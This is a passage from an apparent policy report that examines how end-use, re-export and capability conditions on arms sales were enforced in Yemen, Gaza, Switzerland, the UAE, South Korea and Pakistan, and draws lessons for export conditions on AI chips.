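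The air war resumed on 13 July 2026 with strikes on Sanaa airport, which Human Rights Watch's *Strikes Endangering Civilians in Yemen and Saudi Arabia* (2026) attributes to Yemeni government forces in coalition with Saudi Arabia. DeCamp's *Saudi Attacks in Yemen Have Killed 155 Civilians Since July* (2026) reports the Houthi-run health ministry's count of 155 civilian deaths between 13 July and late October. It also cites Yemen Data Project figures showing that Saudi strikes killed at least 66 civilians in September and that the rate of civilian casualties was the highest since January 2022.

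This time the United States has become more involved in the campaign. It has provided intelligence, and a US official told Al Jazeera that it was again refuelling Saudi jets, eight years after it stopped. Al-Monitor's *US quietly aids Saudi Arabia's Yemen campaign with intel, refueling* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to protect Gulf oil exports while Saudi Arabia takes the brunt of Houthi missiles and drones. An exporter that supports a campaign and has its own interests in it has strong reasons not to look for breaches of its conditions.

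### Whether training and advice reduced the harm

Officials have long argued that staying involved protects civilians better than withdrawing. Between 2017 and 2020, American lawyers taught the law of armed conflict at the Saudi War College. From October 2018, the US Air Force held quarterly seminars for Saudi officers on reducing civilian harm. Since November 2019, the Defense Department has also required buyers of certain bombs and missiles to have the tools to estimate how many bystanders a strike might hit.

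The Air Force assessed its own advisory work up to February 2019 and reported "clear and substantial progress" in how Saudi forces prepared and investigated strikes. But it had no access to the Saudi cell that handled "dynamic" targeting, which covers targets that come up during current operations. A former State Department adviser told GAO that dynamic strikes had caused the vast majority of the civilian casualties, while much of the training concerned strikes planned in advance. He had seen temporary improvements but did not think the effort had worked overall.

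The high death toll in January 2022 counts against the training, though it might have been higher without it. The British campaign group CAAT (2025) sees no sign that similar UK training reduced deaths, but its evidence can't show how many people would have died without the training either. The Defense Department is in the best position to settle the question and has not done so. It agreed in 2022 to assess its training and advice in full. In July 2025 its officials said the work had contributed to "positive outcomes", and by March 2026 they were telling GAO they had had to shift priorities.

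### Written assurances from Israel

In February 2024, four months into Israel's war against Hamas in Gaza, Biden issued National Security Memorandum 20, or NSM-20. Senator Chris Van Hollen had proposed an amendment that served as its precursor, according to Just Security's *Key Takeaways from Biden Administration Report on Israeli Use of US Weapons*. The memorandum required governments that receive certain US-funded weapons to give two promises in writing:

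- They would use the weapons in accordance with international humanitarian law, which is another name for the laws of war.
- They would not arbitrarily obstruct US-backed humanitarian aid in any conflict where they used the weapons.

The memorandum covered weapons that the United States pays for, so Saudi Arabia and the UAE are not on the US State Department's list of countries asked for assurances. Israel and six other governments then at war had 45 days to sign. The department accepted all seven sets of assurances and explained its reasoning in May in its *Report to Congress under Section 2 of the National Security Memorandum* (2024).

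The State Department said it could not reach definite conclusions about individual strikes. The United States had no personnel on the ground in Gaza, and Israel had shared only limited information about the incidents under review. Hamas was fighting from among civilians, so a destroyed home might have been a lawful target. The department added that a reliable judgement can depend on records that only the attacking force has.

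State went further in assessing the war as a whole. Because Israel relies so heavily on American weapons, State wrote, "it is reasonable to assess" that it had used them in ways inconsistent with the laws of war or with best practice for protecting civilians. That statement could be true even if Israel had broken no law, because falling short of best practice isn't illegal. State then argued that individual violations do not disprove a country's overall commitment to the law as long as it investigates them. Israel had criminal investigations open and hundreds of incidents under review, though State knew of no prosecutions over violations or civilian harm since the war began. State therefore judged Israel's assurances "credible and reliable", which allowed deliveries to continue.

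Some of the uncertainty was real, but not all of it was about facts that Israel was withholding. The State Department noted that Israel's crewed attack aircraft are entirely American, so it could tell without bomb fragments that American equipment had probably been used in suspect air strikes. On 1 April 2024, Israeli forces hit a convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen three times and killed seven aid workers, although the charity had coordinated its route with the army. Israel accepted responsibility, acknowledged that its operators had broken the rules of engagement and dismissed officers.

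Elsewhere in the report, State wrote that it was not aware of Israel misusing covered weapons "for purposes inconsistent with the intended purposes", the same sentence it used for Iraq and Kenya. That statement is hard to reconcile with its assessment of Israeli conduct unless "purpose" means something as broad as self-defence. On that reading, an unlawful strike in a defensive war does not violate the purpose clause, which forbids very little once a war has started.

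Gaza was also the first major test of the State Department's new procedure for incidents of civilian harm. By late April 2024, officials and others had submitted 85 alleged incidents there, and the department had closed about 40 percent of them. The report does not give the outcomes.

Critics thought the government had avoided the obvious conclusion. J Street's *Report Assessing Credibility of Israeli Assurances Pursuant to NSM 20* (2024) noted that the State Department raised extremely serious concerns but made no finding that would have required it to act. Duss, in *Flawed NSM-20 Report on Israel Undercuts Administration's Own Efforts*, accused the administration of ignoring "a mountain of evidence". The advocacy group AJC stressed other parts of the administration's report, including Israel's legal review of targets and the lack of any direct indication that it was deliberately targeting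 civilians.

The best evidence that quiet pressure works concerns the second promise, on humanitarian aid. State found that Israel "did not fully cooperate" with efforts to get aid into Gaza, particularly in the first months. On 4 April, three days after the World Central Kitchen strike, Biden obtained specific commitments from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. More aid and commercial supplies entered Gaza that month than in any earlier month of the war. State concluded that Israel was not "currently" restricting American aid as defined by a law that would have cut off assistance to Israel. Pressure seems to have worked here, at least briefly. The demands were specific, such as opening a crossing, and American officials could count the trucks, but they had no comparable way to observe how Israeli officers chose targets.

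### One withheld shipment

In May 2024 Biden held back 1,800 bombs of 2,000 pounds and 1,700 of 500 pounds because he was concerned about how Israel would use them in Rafah, a crowded city in southern Gaza. Other weapons kept arriving, and Israel went ahead with its operation there. Biden released the smaller bombs in July. Trump released the larger ones in January 2025 and revoked NSM-20 the following month.

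Biden withheld the bombs without finding that Israel had broken a promise. He didn't need such a finding, because a president can delay a delivery for almost any policy reason. His administration's arms transfer policy also forbade a transfer if the recipient was "more likely than not" to use the weapons in certain serious violations of the law. Officials can judge that probability without proving what happened in any one strike, so the lack of proof in May doesn't by itself explain why the government withheld so little.

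The revocation ended the requirement for written assurances and for the yearly report to Congress, so the US government no longer has to make a regular public judgement about whether Israel is keeping its promises. Israel is still bound by the three promises in its transfer agreements. The underlying laws on aid obstruction and human rights abuses also still apply, because a president can't repeal a law by memorandum.

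### The Leahy law

The remaining statutes include the Leahy laws, one for the State Department and one for the Defense Department. They bar certain assistance to a unit of a foreign security force if there is credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance or rape. The unit can become eligible again if its government properly addresses the abuse, for example by bringing those responsible to justice.

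This design avoids some of the problems with purpose clauses. "Credible information" is a lower standard than proof, and the penalty falls on one unit, which is easier for diplomats to accept than a ban on a whole country. Officials also vet recipients before delivery. In Colombia, according to the US State Department, they vet the unit and the individual signing for the equipment, as well as every unit that will use it.

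The laws have two large gaps. First, they cover assistance but not purchases, so they did not apply to the tens of billions of dollars of weapons that Saudi Arabia and the UAE bought. When Congress asked the Defense Department whether any coalition partner had become ineligible, the department replied that its partners received no assistance covered by the law for their operations in Yemen. Second, vetting requires officials to know which unit will get the equipment. When they can't tell in advance, the recipient government must agree to withhold it from any unit that the State Department has declared ineligible.

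There is little evidence that the laws change behaviour. Colombia's army has human rights offices down to battalion level and has used legal advisers in operations since 2002, but decades of American training and pressure from the country's own courts and politicians could also explain this. Israel is a less encouraging case. In April 2024 the State Department said that five Israeli units had committed gross violations of human rights before the war. It judged that Israel had dealt with the abuses by four of them, and in August it cleared the fifth, so none lost American assistance. The law succeeded if it led Israel to punish the soldiers responsible, but an exporter keen to avoid a dispute could also accept a weak response.

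### Failing to see a breach and declining to act on one

In Yemen, American officials mostly failed to check how the weapons were used. They had no procedure for investigating misuse and did not start one even after the coalition admitted to killing a busload of children. In Gaza, the State Department gathered reports from the UN, charities and US intelligence agencies, concluded that breaches had probably occurred, and let deliveries continue. Better monitoring would have helped in Yemen, but much less in Gaza, where the government already believed breaches were likely.

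Human Rights Watch (2022) concluded from the Yemen audit that Congress should be more involved in arms sales. NSM-20 required the executive branch to report to Congress, but let the executive branch decide whether its own findings were serious enough to require action. The Leahy laws leave less discretion, since credible information is enough to stop assistance, but officials still decide what counts as credible and whether a government has corrected the problem.

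Both wars also show how much the wording of a condition affects who benefits from missing information. When Israel did not hand over details of its strikes, State treated the facts as uncertain and kept supplying Israel with weapons. Blue Lantern, by contrast, records a company's refusal to cooperate as an unfavourable result. A condition on AI chips could likewise require the buyer to keep records of how it tests and uses its models, and make refusal to produce those records a breach in itself. The exporter would then not have to prove what the buyer had done with the chips, but would still have to be willing to impose the penalty.

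## Conditions on passing weapons on in Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates

A ban on retransfer is in one respect easier to police than a ban on misuse, because an investigator has to show that a weapon is somewhere it shouldn't be but doesn't have to judge whether an air strike was lawful. Even so, such bans have had very different results. Germany and three other European governments asked Switzerland for consent to send Swiss-made weapons to Ukraine, and accepted its refusal. UN experts, journalists and human rights groups have reported that weapons the United Arab Emirates (UAE) bought abroad reached armed groups in Yemen, Libya and Sudan, in some cases despite a promise to the supplier. The UAE denies breaking its promises.

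### How the Swiss rule works

Switzerland normally licenses an arms export only if the buyer is a foreign government, or a company working for one, and that government signs a "non-re-export declaration" (Swiss Parliament, *Kriegsmaterialgesetz (Aufnahme einer Abweichungskompetenz für den Bundesrat)*, 2025). According to the *Ordinance on War Materiel*, the buyer promises not to export, sell, lend or give the equipment to anyone abroad without Swiss consent. Parts of negligible value are exempt.

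In 2012, Swiss hand grenades turned up in the Syrian civil war. The UAE had bought them and then given them to Jordan, according to The Swiss Times' *India shows Swiss inspectors weapons mainly by video* (2024). Switzerland responded by changing its rules so that it could reserve a right to check, in the buyer's country, that the weapons were still there, and it began inspecting weapons it had sold.

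The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), which licenses the exports, made 65 of these inspections in 40 countries between 2012 and the end of 2024, according to its *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (2025). That is about five a year. In 2024 its inspectors went to six countries, while Swiss companies exported arms to 60.

Some of the inspections went badly. In India in November 2023, the Swiss delegation physically inspected only a small proportion of the weapons. It checked others by video call, and one call failed because of a poor internet connection. SECO called the result "unsatisfactory", though it had no evidence that India had passed anything on. Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors* reports that in February 2025 Jordan refused to show inspectors certain weapons, and that there was "no trace" of others. The inspectors could confirm the presence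 of only slightly more than a third of the equipment, and Swissinfo found it unclear what consequences Jordan would face.

A 2018 audit by the Swiss Federal Audit Office (EFK) had already found that inspectors in critical countries could verify only a few of the weapons delivered, according to Swissinfo's *Uncensored report on arms exports reveals shortcomings*. The auditors thought foreign inspections took so much staff time that SECO should consider cutting or outsourcing them and auditing Swiss manufacturers more often.

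SECO does some of its screening before a sale. In 2024 it rejected only one of about 2,000 applications. But companies can ask in advance whether a sale would be acceptable, and SECO turned down six of the 16 that did. One of its reasons was the risk that the buyer would pass the weapons to an undesirable recipient.

### The refusals over Ukraine

Germany asked Switzerland twice in 2022 for permission to send Ukraine 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for the Gepard, an anti-aircraft tank. Germany had bought the rounds decades earlier, and Ukraine needed them to shoot down Russian cruise missiles and drones. Swissinfo's *Switzerland eases arms export rules as its industry is shunned by Europe* recounts that Switzerland refused both times. Robert Habeck, then Germany's vice-chancellor, said, "I cannot understand why Switzerland does not provide Gepard ammunition."

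Switzerland also refused to let Denmark send Piranha III armoured vehicles and Spain send two 35mm anti-aircraft weapons, according to Swissinfo. Switzerland blocked a Dutch plan to have 96 Leopard 1 tanks repaired in Germany and sent to Ukraine. The tanks were in Italy and belonged to Ruag, a Swiss arms company, so Ruag needed a Swiss licence to sell them. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, ruled on Ruag's application on 28 June 2023, according to EFK's *Nachprüfung der Umsetzung einer wesentlichen Empfehlung* (2025).

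The Swiss government had legal reasons for this. The foreign ministry's fact sheet *Neutralität und Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial* (EDA, 2026) explains that a neutral state may let private companies sell arms to countries at war, but must apply any restrictions equally to both sides. The same rule covers consent to retransfer. Switzerland had banned arms exports to Russia, so it could not approve shipments to Ukraine without treating the two sides differently. The War Materiel Act was stricter and barred exports to any country in an armed conflict, even of equipment that was useless in that conflict.

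The German government thought Switzerland's refusal was wrong. Because the ammunition was already in German depots, Switzerland could not have physically stopped Germany from sending it to Ukraine. Germany kept its promise anyway, and in February 2023 it ordered 300,000 new Gepard rounds from the German company Rheinmetall instead.

Private companies were less reliable. In July 2023 the Swiss manufacturer Swiss P Defence delivered 645,000 rounds of ammunition, including 145,000 for sniper rifles, to the Polish firm UMO SP, which had agreed to use them only in Poland. Four days later UMO SP sent them to Ukraine. Swissinfo's *Polish firm blacklisted for breaching Swiss arms embargo* reports that SECO cleared the manufacturer and stopped all further exports to UMO SP, the first time it had imposed this penalty on a foreign arms company. Swissinfo's *German arms dealer blocked from selling Swiss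 weapons* reports that SECO also acted against a German dealer after Swiss-made armoured vehicles appeared in Ukraine. The dealer said that he had the necessary permits and that the vehicles had been demilitarised.

SECO's inspectors did not discover either case. A defence blog and then the newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* reported the Polish shipment, and online pictures from the front showed the vehicles. Customs data revealed a third case, in which three Swiss air pistols reached a hunting shop in Moscow through an Indian company.

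### What the refusals cost Swiss industry

The Dutch parliament decided to stop buying Swiss weapons, and according to media reports Spain and Denmark considered doing the same. Some manufacturers moved production abroad, where the Swiss rule would not apply. Swiss arms exports fell from a record 955 million francs in 2022 to 697 million in 2023 and 665 million in 2024, the lowest figure in six years. European military spending was rising quickly, so the industry's losses were probably larger than this 30 percent fall.

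But arms exports from a small country vary a lot from year to year. They fell by almost half between 2011 and 2013, long before the dispute over Ukraine. In 2025 they recovered by 43 percent to 948 million francs, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Arms Exports Jump as European Defense Spending Booms*. Parliament relaxed the law only in December of that year, so the change can't explain the recovery. New export approvals had already risen from 1.03 billion francs in 2023 to 1.85 billion in 2024, although companies don't use every approval they get.

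The figures for individual countries don't show a general boycott either. Germany, which had complained loudest, nearly doubled its purchases to 386 million francs in 2025, according to SECO's *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial*. Danish purchases halved to 13 million francs. Deliveries often come years after orders, and a single large contract can change a country's total, so it is hard to say how much of either change came from the refusals. The Dutch decision is the clearest evidence of harm, because the parliament acted in direct response to a refusal.

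### The loosening of the law

The industry's complaints persuaded the Swiss parliament. On 19 December 2025 it changed the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Loi fédérale sur le matériel de guerre* (2026) in three main ways:

- The Federal Council may demand a non-re-export declaration when foreign policy, neutrality or security requires one, but it no longer has to demand one as a rule. It will normally waive the declaration for parts that go into an international supply chain.
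- SECO will approve exports to a list of partner countries even if they are at war, unless there are exceptional circumstances and Swiss interests require a refusal.
- The Federal Council may depart from the licensing criteria in exceptional circumstances, and must tell the parliamentary security committees within 24 hours if it does so for a particular case.

Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum. In the meantime, the Swiss Federal Council announced in *Export control exemptions to apply to all EU and EFTA states* (2026) that the remaining European Union members and Iceland would join the list of partners in July. On 29 November 2026, 54.3 percent of voters approved the new law. It covers 36 partner states, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026).

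Supporters argued that the Swiss army needs a domestic arms industry, which can't survive on domestic orders. Keaten (2026) reported in *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* that critics feared extremists and lawless states would get Swiss weapons more easily. The Federal Council has to set when the law takes effect, and Bernet (2026) noted after the vote, in *Die Schweiz lockert Regeln für Rüstungsexport*, that it was still unclear how the rules would work in practice. It is also unclear who benefits. Some news reports describe the freedom to re-export as a privilege of the 36 partners, but the new article on declarations does not mention a list, so the Federal Council could waive the declaration for other buyers too.

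Ukraine gains very little from the reform. It was originally meant to let other countries send Ukraine Swiss weapons, according to Journal21's *Verunglücktes Kriegsmaterialgesetz* (2026), but the right-wing Swiss People's Party objected, and parliament settled on a broad relaxation that left Ukraine out. The change does not apply to weapons that buyers already hold, and buyers will still need consent to pass on new ones that might end up in a conflict zone, according to Meduza's *Swiss voters approve easing restrictions on arms exports to 36 Western countries* (2026). Germany therefore remains bound by the promise it made when it bought its old Gepard rounds.

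The reform may also reduce inspections, because SECO inspects to check compliance with a declaration and has nothing to check if the buyer hasn't signed one. Josef Dittli, a Swiss politician, had suggested a less drastic change, letting the declaration expire after five years for countries with export controls like Switzerland's. That would have let Germany pass on its decades-old ammunition while keeping some control over new sales.

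### Emirati weapons in Yemen and Libya

The UAE took part in the Saudi-led coalition's air campaign in Yemen and also trained and armed local militias. In February 2019 CNN reported that American armoured vehicles had reached several of these militias, including the Giants Brigade. One vehicle had ended up with the Houthis, and CNN used a photograph of its serial number to trace it to a sale to the UAE.

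An Emirati official told CNN that the UAE had not broken its agreements. He argued that the Giants Brigade was part of Yemen's forces and under Emirati supervision, so the coalition still possessed the vehicles collectively. This defence is weak under American law, which requires the President's consent even for passing weapons to an ally's forces. It also doesn't cover the vehicle that the Houthis had, though they may have captured it in battle, which would make its loss diversion rather than deliberate retransfer. The US government opened an investigation.

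Amnesty International published similar findings the same month. It used photographs and videos to identify Belgian-designed Minimi machine guns with the Giants Brigade. It also identified a mortar carrier that combined parts from several countries and that only the UAE was known to have bought.

In Libya, the UAE backed Khalifa Haftar, a commander who tried to capture the capital, Tripoli, in 2019. The UN had banned arms transfers to Libya since 2011, so the UAE was bound by an international embargo as well as by any promise it had made to a supplier. In December 2019, the UN's panel of experts on Libya reported that the UAE had broken the embargo. Part of its evidence was that Haftar's side had a Russian-made Pantsir air defence system mounted on a German MAN truck, a combination only the UAE was known to use. The UAE denied violating the embargo and said it supported the UN's peace efforts.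 Russia had little reason to complain, because Russian mercenaries were also fighting for Haftar.

Another discovery in Libya shows how this kind of tracing can go wrong. In June 2019 forces loyal to the Tripoli government captured one of Haftar's bases and found four American Javelin anti-tank missiles. The *New York Times* reported that markings on the containers pointed to a sale to the UAE. The UAE denied that the missiles were its own, and this was apparently correct. In July the French government admitted that it had bought them from the United States. It said they were damaged and awaiting destruction, and that it had never meant to give them to anyone.

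### Sudan and the assurances to Washington

Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. The US government found in January 2025 that the RSF had committed genocide. A UN arms embargo covers the western region of Darfur, where the RSF is strongest. In January 2024 the UN's panel of experts on Sudan said there were credible allegations that the UAE was flying weapons to the RSF through an airfield in Chad. The UAE replied that the flights carried humanitarian aid, including supplies for a field hospital.

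Investigators then identified equipment from at least four supplier countries:

- France: in November 2024 Amnesty International reported that RSF armoured vehicles made in the UAE carried Galix, a French system that protects a vehicle by launching smoke and other countermeasures. Amnesty recognised it in photographs and videos, and asked the French government to stop its manufacturers from supplying the UAE.
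- Bulgaria: in April 2025 France 24 reported on mortar rounds that fighters opposed to the RSF had filmed after capturing a supply convoy. Markings identified the maker as the Bulgarian company Dunarit, which had exported such rounds to the UAE in 2019. Bulgarian officials said that they had not given permission to re-export them.
- China: in May 2025 Amnesty reported that the RSF was using guided bombs and AH-4 howitzers made by the state-owned company Norinco. It identified a bomb from fragments with markings from 2024, and the howitzers from videos. The UAE is the only country known to have imported the AH-4. Norinco did not answer Amnesty's questions.
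- Britain: in October 2025 the *Guardian* reported on documents, seen by the UN Security Council, that alleged the RSF had British target-practice equipment and vehicle engines. Some of this material came from Sudan's army, which has an obvious interest in blaming the UAE. The newspaper also found that Britain had approved more exports of the same kind to the UAE after the Council first received such allegations.

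The UAE denied arming the RSF. An Emirati official said the howitzer model had been available on the international market for almost a decade, but no other foreign buyer is known, which weakens this answer. The UAE also pointed out that the UN panel's next annual report, in April 2025, made no finding against it.

The Biden administration tried to deal with the problem by obtaining a specific promise from the UAE. In late 2024 two Democrats, Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs, were trying to block a $1.2 billion sale of rockets to the UAE. In December the White House official Brett McGurk wrote to Van Hollen that the UAE had given an assurance that it was not sending weapons to the RSF and would not do so in future. McGurk promised an assessment by 17 January 2025 of whether the UAE was keeping its word, and Van Hollen dropped his attempt to force a vote.

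A week after that deadline, Van Hollen and Jacobs announced that the administration's briefing had confirmed the UAE was still arming the RSF. In October 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American intelligence agencies believed Emirati supplies had increased that year and included Chinese drones. The lawmakers did not publish the briefing, and the intelligence is secret, so outsiders can't check either finding. But both came from the US government, which had accepted the assurance and had good reasons to want it to be true. The UAE was an important security partner and was seeking large numbers of American AI chips. In May 2025 the State Department told Congress that it planned to sell the UAE another $1.4 billion of helicopters and fighter aircraft support.

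The assurance was clear, recent and limited to one armed group, so vague wording can't explain why it failed. The administration also set a deadline for checking it, which most arms agreements lack. But there was no automatic penalty if the check found that the assurance had been broken.

### What the weapons could prove

Investigators could build these cases from outside because weapons leave so much evidence. They can identify the model and maker from a bomb fragment or an abandoned vehicle. They can then use a serial or batch number to trace the weapon to a particular sale, if the manufacturer or its government names the customer. Where there is no number, a rare model or an unusual combination of truck and missile system may narrow the list to one known buyer. The date of manufacture can also rule out a source, since a bomb made in 2024 can't have come from a depot that the RSF looted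 in 2023.

Fighters also unintentionally help outsiders identify weapons. They film themselves with new equipment, and their enemies film what they capture, so a journalist in Paris can read the markings on a crate in Darfur.

Proving how a weapon got from the first buyer to the last is harder. The first buyer may have sent it, lost it or sold it to a middleman, and a serial number doesn't show which. The panels therefore used flight records and witnesses as well as the equipment itself. The suppliers could do more, because they hold the contracts and can ask the buyer to show them the items it bought. SECO's inspections are designed for this, although a buyer can refuse, as Jordan did.

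AI chips also have serial numbers, but a retransferred chip sits in a data centre, where outsiders are much less likely to film it. A chip exporter would have to rely more on its own inspections and records than the UAE's arms suppliers have.

### Why Germany complied and the UAE apparently did not

Germany and the UAE made similar promises, so their different actions afterwards are easier to explain by what each government stood to gain or lose.

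Germany wanted Ukraine to have the ammunition, but 12,400 rounds were not enough to affect the war, and Rheinmetall could make more. Germany is also a major arms exporter that requires its own customers to ask for consent before passing weapons on, as Poland had to in January 2023 when it wanted to send Leopard 2 tanks to Ukraine. Ignoring the Swiss rule would have made it harder for Germany to insist on its own rule.

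The UAE had more to gain from supplying its allies. Haftar's forces and the Yemeni militias gave it influence in wars where it did not want to commit many of its own troops. It also had little to fear from any one supplier, since it could buy from the United States, Europe, China or Russia. Switzerland still sold the UAE 4.9 million francs' worth of arms in 2024, despite its experience in 2012.

Other differences between the two countries may matter. Germany has a free press and an opposition that would have attacked the government for breaking an agreement. It had also asked for permission in public, so a later shipment would have been easy to spot. But the Polish company UMO SP signed a clear promise and broke it within four days, when it had a customer in a war in a neighbouring country, which suggests that being in Europe is not enough to ensure compliance.

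Suppliers' own interests can discourage them from enforcing conditions. Switzerland enforced its re-export rule against friendly governments, lost at least one customer and then relaxed the rule. The United States received evidence that the UAE had broken an assurance and kept selling to it. A buyer that watched both cases would have little reason to expect a heavy penalty for a breach, especially if it placed large orders.

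## Limits on what weapons can do in South Korea and Pakistan

A buyer can defeat an exporter's purpose by making a weapon more powerful than the exporter intended, even if it keeps the weapon at home and fires it only at lawful targets. The United States has tried several ways to prevent this. From 1979 to 2021, South Korea accepted American limits on the range and payload of its ballistic missiles. When Pakistan bought new F-16 fighters in 2006, the United States left out some of the technology, restricted where Pakistan could keep the jets and who could work on them, and put its own staff on the bases. South Korea appears to have kept to its limits, but the United States has accused Pakistan of breaking its terms at least twice.

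### South Korea's missile ceiling

In September 1978 South Korea tested its first ballistic missile, based on the Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile. To get more American technology for its missiles, it agreed in 1979 to limit their range to 180 km and their payload to 500 kg, according to Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* (2021). A missile with that range could reach Pyongyang from near the border, but not the far north of North Korea. The United States wanted to slow the spread of missiles in the region and avoid giving Japan and other neighbours a reason to build their own.

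The agreement, known as the missile guidelines, began as a classified understanding between the two governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). It went further than most arms conditions because it applied to missiles that South Korea designed and built itself. It limited range and payload together because a missile flies farther with a lighter warhead. For the same reason, a test flight can't fully prove compliance.

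| Date | Limit on ballistic missiles | Main reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1979 | 180 km with 500 kg | South Korea wanted US missile technology |
| January 2001 | 300 km with 500 kg | Growing North Korean missile threat |
| October 2012 | 800 km with 500 kg, 500 km with 1 tonne, or 300 km with 2 tonnes | South Korea wanted to reach all of North Korea |
| Late 2017 | 800 km with any payload | North Korea's sixth nuclear test |
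| July 2020 | No change, but space rockets could use solid fuel | South Korea wanted its own satellite launchers |
| May 2021 | None | North Korean threat, and South Korea's wish for full control of its missiles |

Defense News dates the first revision to 1997, but Yang's *South Korea Regains Missile Sovereignty... 'Monster Missile' Emerges* dates it to January 2001. The later date fits better with NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview*, which says that South Korea had to join the Missile Technology Control Regime that year as a condition of the change. The regime's members restrict exports of missile technology and are strictest about missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, which was also South Korea's new ceiling.

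The 2012 revision mattered more militarily. The Carnegie Endowment points out that missiles with a range of 800 km let South Korea hit any part of North Korea from Daegu, in its own south. Launchers that far back are also harder for North Korea to attack. The Asia Business Daily's *The First Ballistic Missile Secretly Developed by the U.S., 'Baekgom'* describes the sliding scale, which allowed heavier warheads at shorter ranges.

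North Korea then tested an intercontinental missile and its sixth nuclear device in 2017, and South Korea and the United States agreed to drop the payload limit. The range limit lasted until their presidents ended the guidelines at a summit in May 2021.

### What South Korea built instead

South Korea built more powerful ballistic missiles as the limits on them were relaxed. The Hyunmoo-2C, which passed its first test launch in June 2015, has a range of 800 km and a 500 kg warhead, the maximum the 2012 revision allowed. After the payload limit was removed, South Korea developed and tested the Hyunmoo-4, which carries 2,000 kg for 800 km, according to Mönch's *Farther, More Precisely*. The later Hyunmoo-5 weighs about 36 tonnes and can carry a warhead of up to 8 tonnes.

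The first of these missiles flew less than three years after the ceiling rose, and the second was ready within four. This suggests that by 2012 the agreement limited South Korea's missiles more than its engineering did. The ceiling may have been the main obstacle long before that. In 1993 North Korea, which was much poorer, tested a missile that analysts thought could fly about 1,000 km. South Korea might not have matched it, though, because without the agreement it would also have received less American help.

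The guidelines treated ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and space rockets separately, according to China Daily (2020), and the 300 km limit of 2001 did not apply to cruise missiles. South Korea put cruise missiles into service with ranges of 500 km in 2006, 1,000 km in 2009 and 1,500 km in 2012. For most of that time, its ballistic missiles were limited to 300 km. So the limit did not stop South Korea from getting weapons that could hit distant targets, including some outside North Korea.

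A cruise missile isn't a full substitute for a ballistic one. It flies like an aeroplane, often low to avoid defences, and is usually more precise. A ballistic missile can carry a much heavier warhead and comes down very fast, which makes it harder to shoot down and helps it penetrate earth and concrete, as The Strategist's *South Korea's impressive force of cruise and ballistic missiles* explains. These qualities matter for destroying underground bunkers, and the guidelines denied them to South Korea at long range until 2017. The timing suggests that the guidelines encouraged the cruise programme but doesn't show that they caused it, since many armed forces want both types and South Korea might have built cruise missiles even without the limits.

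I would expect a ceiling on military missiles to push effort into civilian rockets, but the guidelines restricted those too.

According to The Asia Business Daily's *Why Did the United States Hold Back Korea So Much?*, the revisions of 2012 and 2017 did not ease the limits on the space programme, and the limit on solid propellant lasted until 2020. A solid-fuel rocket can stand ready for launch for years, which makes it a good basis for a long-range missile. South Korea concentrated on liquid-fuelled launchers, and its Nuri rocket put satellites into orbit in 2022. The military restriction therefore also constrained the space programme.

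For ballistic missiles, the guidelines delayed the capability, probably by a decade or more, but did not prevent it permanently. South Korea had strong reasons to accept the delay. It relied on the United States for its defence, could get the ceiling raised by asking, and had another way to hit distant targets while it waited. Nvidia responded to a numerical limit in a similar way when it built chips that fell just below the American threshold.

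### The security plan for Pakistan's F-16s

Pakistan bought 40 F-16s in the 1980s. The United States stopped a further sale after October 1990, when President George H. W. Bush could not certify that Pakistan was not developing a nuclear weapon. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban and agreed to sell it F-16s again. The State Department official Camp (2008) reports in *Pakistan's F-16 Program* that the contracts of September 2006 covered 18 new jets, munitions and 46 upgrade kits for older jets, at a cost of about $3.1 billion.

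Many members of Congress feared that Pakistan would let China examine the jets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan-U.S. Relations* (2006). China was a close military partner of Pakistan. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had also sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. John Hillen, an assistant secretary of state, tried to reassure Congress by describing an unusually strict security plan. The hearing record, the House Committee on International Relations' *Proposed Sale of F-16 Aircraft and Weapons Systems to Pakistan* (2006), includes these terms:

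- Pakistan would receive no aircraft or munitions until its bases complied with the plan.
- It would keep the F-16s and their weapons in restricted areas, apart from equipment from third countries.
- Only approved air force personnel could have routine access, under a "two-man rule".
- Pakistani mechanics could remove and replace certain parts, but contractors and foreigners could not do maintenance.
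- Flights outside Pakistan, and exercises with other countries, needed American approval in advance.
- American staff would monitor compliance, with inventories of the aircraft, munitions and technical data twice a year.

The first of these terms is the most useful for enforcement, because a buyer has most reason to cooperate while it is still waiting for the goods. Pakistan had a long wait for its new jets, the first three of which were due to arrive on 26 June 2010 (Daniel and Miles, 2010, *Delivery of new F-16s to Pakistan shows deepening relations*).

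The committee's leaders still thought the plan was inadequate. Congressman Brad Sherman said that hundreds of Pakistani pilots and engineers would get to know the aircraft, and that any of them could take drawings and pictures to a meeting with Chinese agents. No plan of this kind can solve that problem. Sherman wanted the United States to decide which electronics it could accept losing and leave the rest out.

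The final contract required separate bases for the new F-16s, not just separate storage areas, and Pakistan could not keep aircraft from other countries there or let foreign units visit. The American embassy objected in a June 2007 cable that later leaked (U.S. Embassy Islamabad, *F-16 Security Notes*, 2007). Pakistan's rescue helicopters were mostly Russian and French, so they couldn't share a base with the pilots they might have to rescue. NATO aircraft flying over Afghanistan could not use the bases either. The embassy also pointed out that banning a French helicopter owned by Pakistan doesn't necessarily keep out foreign nationals.

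The embassy asked for "separate but co-located" areas on existing bases, with strict requirements for each, and for easier waivers in emergencies. It supported most of the other terms. Its complaint shows that a condition can be very clear and still suit its purpose badly. An inspector can easily tell whether a Russian helicopter is on a base, but the United States wanted to know whether an unauthorised person had seen the F-16's technology.

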